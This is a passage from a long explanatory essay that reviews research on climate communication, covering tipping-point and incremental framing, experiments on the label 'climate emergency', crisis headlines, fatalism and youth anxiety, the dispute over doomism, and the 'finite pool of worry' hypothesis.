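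Messages about tipping points seem to do little in either direction. Nadeau and colleagues surveyed 851 Norwegians in late 2022 and randomly assigned each to read a short text about either tipping points or climate change in general. On a five-point scale where lower numbers mean more concern, the average moved from 2.46 to 2.37 among those who read about tipping points and stayed at 2.54 among the others. The researchers put the effect at 0.14 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.27, and call it very small. Even this may overstate the effect, since about half of the final gap between the groups existed before they read the texts.

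One reason may be that few people know what a tipping point is. Only 13 per cent of the Norwegians could give a correct example or name a correct feature.

Bellamy (2023) summarizes earlier studies with conflicting results. In a survey of 287 people at the University of East Anglia, he and Hulme found that tipping points produced a strong narrative of helplessness and collapse. A later online experiment with 381 people found that describing climate change as nonlinear did not make it seem less controllable or more catastrophic. The experiment deserves more weight on this point because it compared people who had read different descriptions. In a third study, 404 people who saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film about the collapse of the AMOC, became more concerned about climate change but thought abrupt changes less likely and further off, perhaps because the film made the idea look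 like fiction.

### What a fraction of a degree costs

The main alternative to deadlines and cliffs is incremental framing, which holds that harm grows with each step, so that every fraction of a degree matters. It rests on a simple piece of physics: warming rises almost in proportion to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted. In its 2021 report the IPCC estimated that each 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. This year's emissions are about 43.3 billion tonnes, so the warming they cause is

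43.3 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.02°C

At that rate CO2 alone adds a tenth of a degree about every five years. The same multiplication works for any quantity of CO2.

| Source of emissions | CO2 | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| One average European's fossil emissions in a year | 7 tonnes | 0.000000000003°C |
| The world this year | 43.3 billion tonnes | 0.02°C |
| The world, if emissions fall in a straight line to zero over 30 years | 650 billion tonnes | 0.29°C |
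| The world, if the same decline takes 40 years | 870 billion tonnes | 0.39°C |

(These figures leave out methane and other pollutants, and the figure for one European uses Allen's average.)

The last two rows show the strength of incremental framing. Taking ten more years to reach zero adds about a tenth of a degree of warming, whether or not the world has already passed 1.5°C. The calculation doesn't depend on a deadline, so nobody has to explain why one passed without catastrophe. A government that has missed a target still has as much reason to cut each further tonne as it had before.

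Allen uses the same reasoning to estimate a cost. Every year without cuts adds another 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that today's teenagers may have to remove from the air if they want to save corals or Arctic ice. At £200 a tonne, which is near the bottom of his range, removing each year's emissions would cost £8 trillion. He calls climate change "a festering injustice" and thinks it should make people angry for that reason.

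### Where the incremental view falls short

Tiny fractions of a degree are hard to get excited about. A European who gave up fossil fuels for a year would prevent about three trillionths of a degree of warming, and any company or small country can truthfully say that its own share of warming is barely measurable. The refutation in Kohl and Stenhouse's experiment included the message that any action at any time makes a difference. Readers felt more capable, but the study did not find that they wanted their governments to do more. This is only one experiment, but it fits the worry that people may take "every fraction matters" as reassurance.

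The arithmetic also counts every tonne as equally harmful, which may be wrong if there are tipping points. Richard Murphy, who writes the blog Tax Research UK, found it "bizarre" that Allen's essay did not consider them, and objected that no trust fund will put methane back into frozen ground. Allen's bill does depend on people being able to undo the damage later by removing CO2. This is roughly true for temperature, but an ice sheet that has passed its threshold will not return when the temperature does. Adding up the odds of crossing a threshold, as in the AMOC example, partly fixes this weakness, but some losses are still permanent, and a slogan about fractions doesn't convey that.

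A more practical weakness of "every fraction of a degree matters" is that it sets no standard for judging a government. If every reduction counts, any government that reduces emissions at all can claim to be doing its part. Carbon Brief quotes the warning of "a rapidly closing window of opportunity" in the IPCC's 2023 report. The phrase conveys urgency without naming a year, but no voter or court could use it to show that a minister had failed. By contrast, Reynolds could assess the 2017 essay target by target because Figueres and her co-authors had given numbers and a date.

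Critics of deadlines can accept most of this. Kopp and colleagues call precise targets such as those in the Paris Agreement "valuable milestones", as long as nobody mistakes them for physical limits. A government can promise to halve emissions by 2030 without suggesting that 2031 will be too late, and if it fails, people can still estimate the harm from the extra warming. Because North Northamptonshire council's original promise included a date, the opposition could show that the council had put off its goal by twenty years.

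## Does emergency language change what the public thinks and does?

Campaigners adopted the word "emergency" because they expected it to rouse people, and some critics oppose it because they expect it to make people give up. Researchers have tested both expectations for more than a decade, and in most experiments the word made no measurable difference.

People arguing about these experiments tend to mix up three features of a message. The label is the name a writer gives the problem, such as "climate change" or "climate emergency". The tone is the feeling the message conveys by stressing, for example, disaster or progress. The content is what the message is about, such as the damage from a wildfire or a state's plan to cut emissions. A newspaper can put "climate emergency" above a cheerful story about solar panels, so an experiment that changes only the label doesn't measure the effect of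 frightening stories.

### Changing only the label

The experiment closest to The Guardian's change of vocabulary is Feldman and Hart's *Upping the ante?* (2021), which had 2,333 participants (New Statesman, 2021). Feldman and Hart made up tweets that appeared to come from the Associated Press, each with a headline, a picture and the opening of a story. Some participants read about "climate change", others about the "climate crisis" or the "climate emergency". Some tweets also focused on the impacts of climate change, some on action against it, and some on both.

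Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports that the term "climate emergency" had no effect on fear, hope, support for climate policy, intentions to act politically, or collective efficacy, the belief that people can solve a problem by acting together. But it made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy than "climate change" did.

This experiment rules out a large effect of the label, but with roughly 780 readers for each label, it could easily have missed one as small as a tenth of a standard deviation.

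Some commentators overstated the result. Hoffman (2021), in *New Report Reveals Media’s Climate Alarmism Irks Readers*, wrote that alarmist phrasing makes people "less engaged in environmental advocacy", but then quoted the study's abstract, which reports "no effect of terminology".

### Was there a backlash in Taiwan?

People who think the stronger label backfires often cite a telephone survey from November 2019, reported in *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling on reactions of the Taiwanese public* (Hung and Bayrak, 2020). Hung and Bayrak asked 1,892 people 13 questions, using "climate change" in every question for about half of them and "climate crisis" for the rest. They did not test "climate emergency", which was still new to Taiwanese newspapers. In the sample as a whole, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the 13 questions.

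The backlash appeared only when Hung and Bayrak divided the sample into smaller groups. People they call hierarchical had slightly less faith in collective action when they heard "crisis" (4.18 against 4.33 on a five-point scale). Grist, an environmental news site, describes this as a backlash among people "with a conservative outlook", but Hung and Bayrak did not ask about politics. They classed people as hierarchical if, from four statements about environmental problems, they chose "the government should dictate clear rules", which would not appeal to many American conservatives.

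It is also unclear whether there was any backlash. Hung and Bayrak compared the labels on 13 questions in ten overlapping groups, defined by sex, age, education and worldview, which makes 130 comparisons. If the label had no effect on anyone, about 5 per cent of these, or six or seven, would still be statistically significant by chance. They found eight, and some of those were favourable to "crisis". For instance, women were more willing to reduce their own impact when they heard "crisis", although this result disappeared under a different statistical test.

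The largest differences were among people who trust technology to solve environmental problems. Those asked about the "climate crisis" said they discussed it with family and friends less often than those asked about "climate change" did. But the whole survey included fewer than 60 people who trust technology in this way. The question was also about past conversations, which a word in a telephone interview cannot change. Some people may have answered literally, because they had talked about climate change but never about a "crisis".

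### Familiar and unfamiliar words

The best evidence for a small disadvantage comes from the United States. Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024), in *Should we change the term we use for “climate change”?*, compared five terms among 5,137 residents. Canada's National Observer (2024) reports the share of people who said they were concerned:

| Term | Concerned |
|---|---|
| "Climate change" or "global warming" | about 70% |
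| "Climate crisis" or "climate emergency" | 65% |
| "Climate justice" | 48% |

If the groups were equal in size, about 1,000 people read each term. A gap of five percentage points between two terms would then have a margin of error of about four points, so the gap is probably real but could be tiny.

Bruine de Bruin and her co-authors found that people generally expressed less concern and less support for policy when they did not know the term. This would explain why the unfamiliar term "climate justice" did so badly. It also suggests that the disadvantage of "climate emergency" could shrink as the term becomes more common. Bruine de Bruin is not convinced that greater familiarity would help, and advises writers to avoid "overheated language" and use words people understand.

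That advice is reasonable for a leaflet, but it is not evidence that "emergency" does much harm. The researchers call the differences between terms "small at best", according to Young's (2025) summary for the British Psychological Society, *Calling it the ‘climate crisis’ doesn’t spur more action*.

Young also describes the broadest test of labels so far. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared ten terms, including "climate emergency", "global heating" and "global boiling", in two experiments, the first across 63 countries and the second in the United States. Young gives the samples as 6,132 and 1,601 people, though the abstract of an earlier version gives 6,132 as the total for both. About 74 per cent of participants in the first experiment and 57 per cent in the second were willing to take climate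 action, whichever term they read. This result held across age, education and political ideology.

Wording had more effect in the past. In 2011 Jonathon Schuldt and two colleagues reported that 75 per cent of Americans believed in "climate change" but only 68 per cent in "global warming". According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the difference came from Republicans, 60 per cent of whom believed in "climate change" and 44 per cent in "global warming". Goldwert and colleagues accept that labels may once have influenced attitudes, but conclude that they no longer do and that working on subtle differences in wording is "not an effective use of resources".

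### Changing the tone

Tone has clearer effects than labels. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments for *Affective Framing of Environmental News Headlines Influences Engagement, Donations, and Memory*. Journalists from the Associated Press and the Tampa Bay Times collaborated on the research, according to the Center for Media at Risk's *How Climate News Framing Impacts Readers* (2026). Some participants saw headlines from real environmental stories rewritten to stress either crisis or opportunity, while others saw the originals. In one sample headline, climate change "threatens to destroy" a village in Alaska.

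Rewriting news stories to emphasize either crisis or opportunity made people more willing to read and share them. The crisis versions increased sharing the most and also increased donations of real money to charity. But readers remembered the details of the crisis versions less well than those of the originals, and the details of the opportunity versions better.

So a charity launching an appeal and a newspaper explaining a policy might reasonably choose different headlines. The donations also count against the claim that crisis messages leave people unable to act, at least when the action is quick and people can take it straight after reading the headline.

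### A tournament in 63 countries

The largest experiment compared a gloomy message with ten other ways of encouraging climate action. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) asked behavioural scientists around the world to propose interventions and chose 11 to test together, which makes them easier to compare. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* points out that when researchers test messages in separate studies, differences in the samples, tasks or time of year may explain the results.

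Vlasceanu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of the 11 interventions or to a control group, which read an extract from *Great Expectations*. Between July 2022 and July 2023, 83,927 people completed the survey. The researchers analysed the answers of the 59,440 who passed the attention checks and a practice task.

The gloomy message, which came with pictures, told people that climate change was happening faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas had barely begun to imagine the terrors ahead. People rated their emotions before and after reading it. This condition changed both the tone and the content, and did not test the effect of the word "emergency".

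Vlasceanu and colleagues measured four outcomes.

| Outcome | How they measured it | Most effective intervention | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | agreement with four statements, 0–100 | making climate change feel close to home | +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policy | agreement with nine policies, 0–100 | writing a letter to a child who will read it as an adult | +2.6 points |
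| Sharing on social media | willing or unwilling to share a fact about diet | the gloomy message | +12.1% |
| Tree planting | pages of a tedious task completed, 0–8 | none | no increase |

The 12.1 per cent increase in sharing was by far the largest effect in the tournament, with a narrow uncertainty range of 9.8 to 14.6. Even people who doubted climate change became more willing to share. But participants were agreeing, with a single click, to share a tip about eating less meat and dairy, not the gloomy text itself. The figure also excludes the third of participants who didn't use social media.

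The tree-planting task required more effort. Participants searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For every page a participant finished, the researchers paid for a real tree. People who had read the gloomy message completed fewer pages than the control group.

### Did gloom make people give up?

Vlasceanu and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in tree planting. People who had just read about overwhelming damage may have thought that planting a few trees was futile. Or they may have run out of time, because the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and the tree task came at the end of the survey.

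The other interventions' results favour the second explanation. Three of them also reduced tree planting, and two of those three were not gloomy. One was the letter to a child, in which people described what they had done for the planet. The other was a flier that invited people to "do it together", followed by 15 questions. Neither seems likely to make people feel helpless, but both took several minutes.

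After adjusting for the time people had spent, the researchers found that five other interventions increased tree planting. Some of the negative effects remained, so time may not explain everything, and the researchers had not planned the adjustment in advance. They suggest testing the messages on actions that take no time, such as donations. In Sinclair and colleagues' experiments, crisis headlines increased donations.

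A clearer warning for campaigners is that the gloomy message reduced support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, up to about 65 on the 100-point scale. These are the people campaigners most need to persuade. The researchers had to estimate people's prior beliefs, but their sample was very large. In Sinclair and colleagues' terms, a crisis message may get attention, but the tournament results suggest that some of that attention is hostile.

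Alarming content did not always backfire. The intervention that increased belief the most made climate change feel close to home. It told Americans about a deadly heatwave and two hurricanes, and asked everyone to imagine such things happening to their own families. Another intervention warned of up to 6.5°C of warming, "gigantic wildfires" and shortages of food and water, then asked people to write a letter from their future selves about what they should have done. Both increased support for climate policy among people who already believed at least modestly in climate change. Both also asked people to do something with the information, which the gloomy message did not.

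### Fear and a way to act

Health psychologists have long argued that fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour through fear, work best when they also build efficacy, the belief that one can do something about the danger. A warning about lung cancer, for instance, should work better if it includes the number of a service that helps smokers quit.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, mostly support this. In a 2015 meta-analysis in Psychological Bulletin, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers with about 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. They worked better when they included information about efficacy, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues had reached a less encouraging result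 in 2013, using a much smaller set of experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. They found that a threat worked only when efficacy was high.

The analogy with climate change is imperfect because a smoker can remove most of the danger by quitting, but nobody can stop global warming alone. Climate messages therefore have to persuade people that they can succeed together. In Feldman and Hart's experiment, stories about impacts increased fear and lowered people's belief that action could work. Stories about action made people more hopeful, and readers found stories about solutions more credible. Feldman told Grist that a focus on threats and political conflict "can be very immobilizing", but her study measured feelings and intentions, not whether anyone stopped acting.

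A campaigner who wants to use fear should therefore worry less about the word "emergency" and more about what follows it. The headlines "Climate emergency: town floods again" and "Climate emergency: town votes to build flood defences" use the same label, but only the second gives readers a reason to think action is possible.

### Why a single tweet is a weak test

All these experiments measured people's reactions within minutes of a short message. Feldman and Hart's participants read a few tweets, whereas a regular reader of The Guardian has now seen its preferred terms for more than seven years. Repetition might build support for action, or it might make people stop paying attention. Axios mentions both possibilities, but the experiments were too short to test either, or to show whether years of alarm cause lasting anxiety or fatalism.

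The control groups are also a problem, because participants in these experiments already knew the idea of a climate emergency. The new labels were widespread by the time Feldman and Hart ran their study. Grist cites a report that "climate crisis" was 20 times as common in 2021 as in 2018, and "climate emergency" 76 times as common. One more mention might have no effect even if earlier ones had changed people's minds. Feldman suspects that people no longer notice the difference between the terms.

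Many people's belief in climate change had little room to rise. In the 63-country tournament, belief already averaged 85.7 out of 100, on a scale that included the statement "Climate change is a global emergency". One of the 11 interventions told people what percentage of people in their country agreed with that statement (65 per cent in the United States). It had no effect on belief or support for policy.

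Intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour, since it is easy to tell a researcher that you will eat less meat or vote for a greener party. The donations and the tree task are better measures because people gave up money or time, but they cover only a few minutes of someone's life. None of the experiments followed people to see whether they later voted differently, joined a campaign or bought a heat pump.

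### What the null results mean for each side

About the same number of people responded whichever term they read, so campaigners can no longer claim that the public would respond if only journalists used the right word. An opinion piece in The Guardian, quoted by Grist, had argued that "until we call it a crisis, no one will listen".

But many people, including The Guardian's editor and the scientists who declared an emergency in 2019, use the word because they think it is accurate. Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025), which responds to the null results, defends careful word choice on moral, historical and legal grounds. If "emergency" is accurate, its failure to persuade is no reason to drop it. A loss of credibility would be a better reason, because readers who distrust a newspaper may also distrust its facts. But Feldman and Hart found only a slight loss, and Feldman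 does not think anyone needs to stop using the term.

The experiments give little support to critics of the word either. Hung and Bayrak tested several of the critics' predictions, including that "crisis" would lead people to leave the problem to governments, push it above other concerns or make them feel powerless. They found no sign of these effects in the sample as a whole. In Kohl and Stenhouse's experiment, people who read about a deadline felt more able to act. There is stronger evidence that gloomy messages put off doubters, but it concerns frightening descriptions of the future, which a writer can produce without using the word "emergency".

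The experiments also leave out most of what campaigners hoped for and what critics like Mike Hulme fear. Petitions for climate emergency declarations were addressed to councils and parliaments, and no experiment has randomly assigned councillors to declare an emergency. The word might influence which stories an editor commissions, or whether a climate plan reaches a council's agenda, without changing the mind of anyone who reads it in a tweet. If The Guardian published twice as many climate stories because its editors had come to see the subject as an emergency, an experiment that gave every participant the same number of stories would not detect the effect. Nor would it detect a council neglecting its other work because it had declared an emergency.

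## Does alarm breed fatalism, anxiety and burnout?

The experiments on emergency language lasted a few minutes, but critics worry about what years of alarm do to people. They argue that alarming messages make people feel threatened by a problem that they think neither they nor anyone else can do anything about. To escape the feeling, the argument goes, these people avoid the subject or decide that all is lost, and then do less than they would have done without the alarm.

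Kim Witte suggested in 1992 that frightened people who think they cannot control a danger may try to control their fear instead. For example, someone who hears on the radio that a river will flood her house, but has no sandbags, may just turn the radio off.

### Did emergency language make young people anxious?

The figures people usually quote come from *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), an online survey of 1,000 people aged 16 to 25 in each of ten countries, including Finland, India and Nigeria. The researchers did not reveal the topic in advance, so worried people had no special reason to take part.

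| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Very or extremely worried about climate change | 59% |
| Feelings about it harm daily life | over 45% |
| "The future is frightening" | 75% |
| "Humanity is doomed" | 56% |
| Hesitant to have children | 39% |
| Climate change makes them feel optimistic | 31% |

These numbers show that distress is common, but not how severe it is. For most of the feelings and thoughts, people could answer only "yes", "no" or "prefer not to say", so a passing thought that humanity is doomed counted the same as daily dread. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that they used no standard psychological scale and did not measure mental health. *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults* points out that researchers define climate anxiety, worry and distress inconsistently, which makes other studies hard to compare with this survey. The campaign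 group Avaaz paid for the survey but had no part in the analysis.

The survey also cannot show that emergency language caused the distress, because it measured feelings at one time and not what people had read or heard. Children were already worried before the campaign for emergency declarations began. *Children and youth in the climate crisis* cites a survey from 2013, three years before Darebin's declaration, in which 74 per cent of British 11- to 16-year-olds worried about how climate change would affect their future. Hickman and colleagues found more worry in poorer countries that climate change had hit harder. Among the richer countries, worry was highest in Portugal, where wildfires had increased sharply since 2017. Experience of disasters could explain this pattern at least as well as emergency language.

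Hickman and colleagues themselves blame governments. People who felt more betrayed by their governments' response also had more negative thoughts about climate change (a correlation of 0.47, where 1 is perfect). When the researchers compared people who were equally worried, the correlation was still 0.32.

People who reported more harm to their daily lives also tended to feel slightly more reassured by governments (a correlation of 0.21), which fits this explanation badly. Differences between countries may be responsible. Young Indians, for example, scored high on both reassurance and betrayal. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about inferring causes from these correlations.

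Public discussion of climate science may not have become more fatalistic. Merry and Mattingly (2024), in *Framing the climate crisis*, used software to look for signs of dread and fatalism in news stories and environmental groups' statements about IPCC reports from 2013 to 2022. They found little change in tone or content. The study didn't measure how readers reacted, and IPCC reports are only part of what people hear about the climate. Still, if the language changed so little, it can hardly explain a large change in how people feel.

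### Do people who feel powerless give up?

Worry and a sense of powerlessness about climate change do not always lead to despair. *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* followed young Australians for a year. At the start, 91 per cent worried about the effects of climate change, and 71.5 per cent did not believe that their own actions were making a difference. Yet "hopeless" was among the emotions they felt least, well behind "powerless", and their average distress score barely changed over the year, from 18.8 to 18.2. A teenager can reasonably think that her own recycling achieves nothing and still believe that governments can cut emissions.

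Surveys of adults have used a more direct question about fatalism. In *Climate Change in the American Mind, April 2022*, Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2022) asked Americans whether it was already too late to do anything about global warming. Yale University and George Mason University repeated the question in the autumn 2023 survey in that series. Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from 23,704 adults in 31 countries.

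| Place and date | Too late | Not too late | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, April 2022 | 17% | 61% | Leiserowitz and colleagues |
| United States, autumn 2023 | 13% | 60% | Yale University and George Mason University |
| United States, early 2026 | 21% | 48% | Ipsos |
| Great Britain, early 2026 | 17% | 57% | Ipsos |
| Canada, early 2026 | 17% | 52% | Ipsos |
| India, early 2026 | 62% | 21% | Ipsos |
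| Average of 31 countries, early 2026 | 25% | 48% | Ipsos |

The American figures do not show that fatalism rose between 2023 and 2026, because the questions differed. Ipsos asked whether climate change was "beyond our control" as well as whether it was too late, and someone who thinks warming is natural could agree that it is beyond our control without ever having felt alarmed.

Britain and Canada have the lowest share of fatalists among the 31 countries, although both their parliaments have declared a climate emergency. Britain's was one of the first to do so, and the country is also home to Extinction Rebellion and The Guardian. Only in India and Japan did more people agree than disagree that it was too late. Countries differ in too many ways for this to settle the matter, but the critics' argument would lead us to expect more fatalism where emergency rhetoric is prominent.

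Americans have become more pessimistic about climate change on some measures. In November 2025, 40 per cent felt hopeless about global warming, up six percentage points since the spring, while 37 per cent felt hopeful, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026). In March 2026, Pew Research Center found that about six in ten Americans thought the world's countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects. Among Democrats, the share had risen from 51 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent. Over that period, Donald Trump returned to office and began to withdraw the United States from the Paris Agreement, which gave Democrats a reason for pessimism unrelated to emergency rhetoric.

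People can also expect governments to fail and still think they could succeed. In a YouGov poll (2026), nearly half of Americans expected to see catastrophic effects of climate change in their lifetimes, and majorities wanted the country to do more about it.

### Doubt that goes with action

The difference between expecting failure and believing that nothing can be done matters for political action. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes research on Americans who accepted that the climate was changing. The researchers distinguished two kinds of hope and two kinds of doubt. In December 2013 they asked 1,310 people which climate policies they supported and how willing they were to take political action, such as signing a petition or contacting an official.

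| Attitude | Typical statement | Link with policy support | Link with willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | "humanity will rise to the occasion" | +0.20 | +0.17 |
| False hope | "nature will take care of it" | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Constructive doubt | "most people are unwilling to take individual action" | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| Fatalistic doubt | "you can't fight Mother Nature" | −0.25 | −0.29 |

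(Each number shows how strongly an attitude went with support or willingness to act, among people who were alike in the other three attitudes. Zero would mean no link.)

Fatalists were less willing to act, as the critics would expect. People who doubted that others would do enough were slightly more willing to act, especially if they also had constructive hope. A message can therefore be pessimistic about whether people will do enough without encouraging them to give up, as long as it doesn't suggest that nothing would help.

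The survey cannot show that fatalism caused the inaction. Someone who doesn't want to pay more for petrol may find it convenient to believe that paying would be pointless.

The fatalists in this survey also don't seem to have been worn down by alarm. Those who thought that humans could do nothing also tended to think that nature or technology would fix the problem (a correlation of 0.64). Earlier that year, the researchers had asked a separate group to explain their doubts in their own words. Only 6 per cent of the answers were that it was too late, and conservatives gave this answer more often than liberals did. A quarter of the answers were about people not caring enough or not wanting to change. This was before the wave of emergency declarations, so today's fatalists may be different. But some people evidently become fatalistic through indifference or religious belief, and softer headlines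 would not make them less so.

### Anxiety and burnout among activists

Activists hear more alarming messages than most people do, and write many themselves. If years of alarm wear people out, activists should be among the first to suffer. Psychologists use "burnout" for a combination of exhaustion, cynicism and a feeling of no longer achieving anything, which builds up under prolonged stress. Believing in an emergency could plausibly lead to it. A volunteer who thinks every week counts may feel guilty about taking a weekend off, work until she is exhausted and then leave the movement.

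Some evidence suggests that activists are more anxious than other people, but it comes from small groups. *Understanding youths' concerns about climate change* draws on interviews with young people in France and the United States, in which self-described activists seemed more likely to describe symptoms of anxiety, often after a moment when they became acutely aware of the crisis. A 16-year-old American recalled a "sense of dread" in middle school, when she believed she would die within a few years unless she went vegan, because the earth would "combust". Critics of alarm have this sort of belief in mind, although it isn't clear from her account where she got it.

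Guilt was also common in the interviews, but much of it was about doing too little. A 12-year-old said she felt guilty because she hadn't done much to prevent climate change. That feeling might push one child to join a campaign and another to avoid the subject, and we can't tell from interviews with a few young people which happens more often.

*Hope, Coping and Eco-Anxiety* combines interviews with a survey of 46 young Australians, fewer than half of whom belonged to an organized group. Asked how often they felt worried about climate change, on a scale from 1 ("almost never") to 4 ("almost always"), members averaged 3.76 and non-members 2.76. The gap is large, but with so few people it is only a rough estimate. It may arise because worried people join groups or because people in groups hear more that worries them.

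Anxiety does not usually seem to stop people from acting. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* reviews earlier research and concludes that climate anxiety often prompts people to act, though intense anxiety can sometimes paralyse them, and that it is more likely to help when people also have hope and ways of coping.

The anxiety can still be harmful. *Hope and Fear* cites research finding that young Californians who felt nervous, depressed or stressed about climate change were also more likely to suffer general psychological distress and suicidal thoughts. The distress may have come first and made them more pessimistic about everything, including the climate. Either way, young people who campaign actively can still need help.

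These findings are about worry and guilt, not exhaustion or dropout, and anxious activists are not necessarily burnt out. Researchers could test whether alarm causes burnout by following new members of Extinction Rebellion or Fridays for Future, the school strikers' movement, for several years and recording their hours, their sleep and who leaves. They would also need to compare these members with volunteers for a less frightening cause, because long hours and internal quarrels exhaust people in any movement. Studies of strain among people who work on AI risk would need the same kind of comparison.

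### The dispute over "doomism"

The climate scientist Michael Mann has campaigned for years against what he calls "doomism", the belief that catastrophic warming is now inevitable and that nothing can be done. He has written that doomism may threaten climate action more than denial does. In *Urgency and Agency*, an interview with Behavioral Scientist, he instead recommends stressing both how serious the problem is and how much people can still do.

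Mann and Hotez (2025) argue in *Action on climate change faces new threat* that doomism helps polluters by persuading would-be campaigners that their cause is hopeless and by turning them against scientists. They describe activists who dismiss Mann's message as "hopium", and say bots and trolls have encouraged the quarrel.

The surveys support Mann's view that fatalists do less, but not the impression that fatalists are very common. Ross, in *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, surveyed 1,431 Canadians in August and September 2025 and found that 11 to 12 per cent thought climate action no longer mattered. Canadians guessed that the figure was 42 per cent. Fatalism was more common among heavy users of social media, and as many as 37 per cent of Bluesky users described themselves as doomers. Mann and Hotez take their examples from Twitter, where scientists may well meet far more doomers than they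 would offline. A few hostile tweets also can't show how many people the bots have convinced.

The researchers who ran the 63-country tournament wrote in Scientific American that Mann was right that gloom can demoralize people. They cited the drop in tree planting, although lack of time may explain much of that drop.

Mann and Hotez weaken their case by using the term "soft doomism" too broadly. They apply it to the view that cutting emissions will not be enough to prevent catastrophic warming, and name the climate scientists Kevin Anderson and James Hansen as examples. Geoengineering may be dangerous, but Hansen hasn't given up if he wants governments to consider it as well as cutting emissions.

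In late 2023 Hansen wrote on Twitter that the 1.5°C and 2°C targets were "dead". Mann and Hotez object that he was mixing a guess about politics with a claim about physics. Their objection is reasonable for 2°C, because that target still fits within the carbon budget. Hansen was right about 1.5°C, although Mann and Hotez wrote as late as 2025 that rapid emissions cuts could still prevent that much warming.

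That example shows why some people distrust reassuring messages. They reply to Mann that the public is entitled to the truth even when it is discouraging. *Children and youth in the climate crisis* argues that hiding the crisis from children is "neither possible nor right", since the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives them a right to know about matters that affect their future. Hickman and colleagues think adults must acknowledge the obstacles before offering young people hope. Other critics find hopeful messages paternalistic, and warn that stories about the unstoppable rise of clean energy can make political effort seem unnecessary.

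The evidence supports being frank about climate change in so far as most young people already know and worry about it, and people can doubt that the world will do enough without giving up. But being frank also means rejecting the doomers' central claim that it is too late to do anything, because each tonne of CO2 adds to warming. A scientist can tell a class of 15-year-olds that the world has missed the 1.5°C target, that the 2°C target is in danger and that the difference between 2°C and 2.7°C will matter for the rest of their lives.

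Sometimes the discouraging message comes from a trusted ally, as when David Suzuki, Canada's best-known environmentalist, told the news site iPolitics in July 2025 that the fight against climate change was lost. Ross found that about 18 per cent of Canadians remembered the "it's too late" headline some weeks later. Of those who had come across it, 54 per cent had discussed it with others, and they mostly reacted with frustration, helplessness and anxiety. Nobody knows whether they did less about climate change afterwards, and Ross calls for research on this. Bilén has registered a large experiment, *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, on Americans' beliefs about the long-term effects of climate change. The experiment is due to end in January 2027.

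## Do worries crowd one another out, and do people tire of crises?

People can lose interest in climate change without becoming fatalists if a war or a jump in food prices gives them something else to worry about. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, more worry about one threat leaves less for others. Mike Hulme relies on a similar idea when he warns that a climate emergency will push other problems aside.

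### Worried farmers in Argentina

The psychologist Elke Weber popularized the idea among climate writers. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, credits the underlying observation to a 1991 paper by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. She wanted to explain why global warming did not frighten people, and thought vivid descriptions of its consequences might make them more concerned. But she warned that people could then worry less about other dangers, so scientists and policymakers should decide which "portfolio of risks" they want the public to keep in mind.

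Her main evidence came from farmers on the Argentine Pampas. Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004), in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*, asked them to plan a season's crops twice, the second time with a forecast of bad weather. Each time, the farmers rated their worry about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices from 0 to 10. With the forecast, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although nothing political had changed. The scale did not force this trade-off, since they could have given all four worries a 10.

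This is weak evidence for a general claim about the human mind. The same farmers did the exercise twice, and politics may have bothered them less the second time because they had already thought about it. The forecast also had little effect on their plans, and most kept to the crop rotation their farming association recommended.

### Worry, attention, priority and money

People can shift their attention, priorities and money from climate change to a new problem without becoming less worried about climate change. Suppose a woman's son breaks his leg badly. For a month she reads nothing about the climate, and she spends the savings she had set aside for a heat pump on his physiotherapy. If a pollster asks for her biggest problem, she says it is her son's leg. But if asked how worried she is about climate change, she may give the same answer as she did a year ago.

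Attention and money are limited, and only one problem can be the top priority, but worry has no such obvious limit. Some psychologists expect worry about one threat to spread to others, which they call affect generalization. For example, a person who has just been burgled may also start to worry about fire.

### What the pandemic did to worry

COVID-19 gave researchers a natural experiment because it frightened people worldwide within a few weeks. If people have a finite pool of worry, their worry about climate change should have fallen.

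In Britain, concern about climate change hardly changed during the pandemic. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, questioned the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, how serious it was for themselves and their families, ratings fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55 per cent called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33 per cent chose COVID-19. When asked about the UK's future, people chose the two in almost equal numbers.

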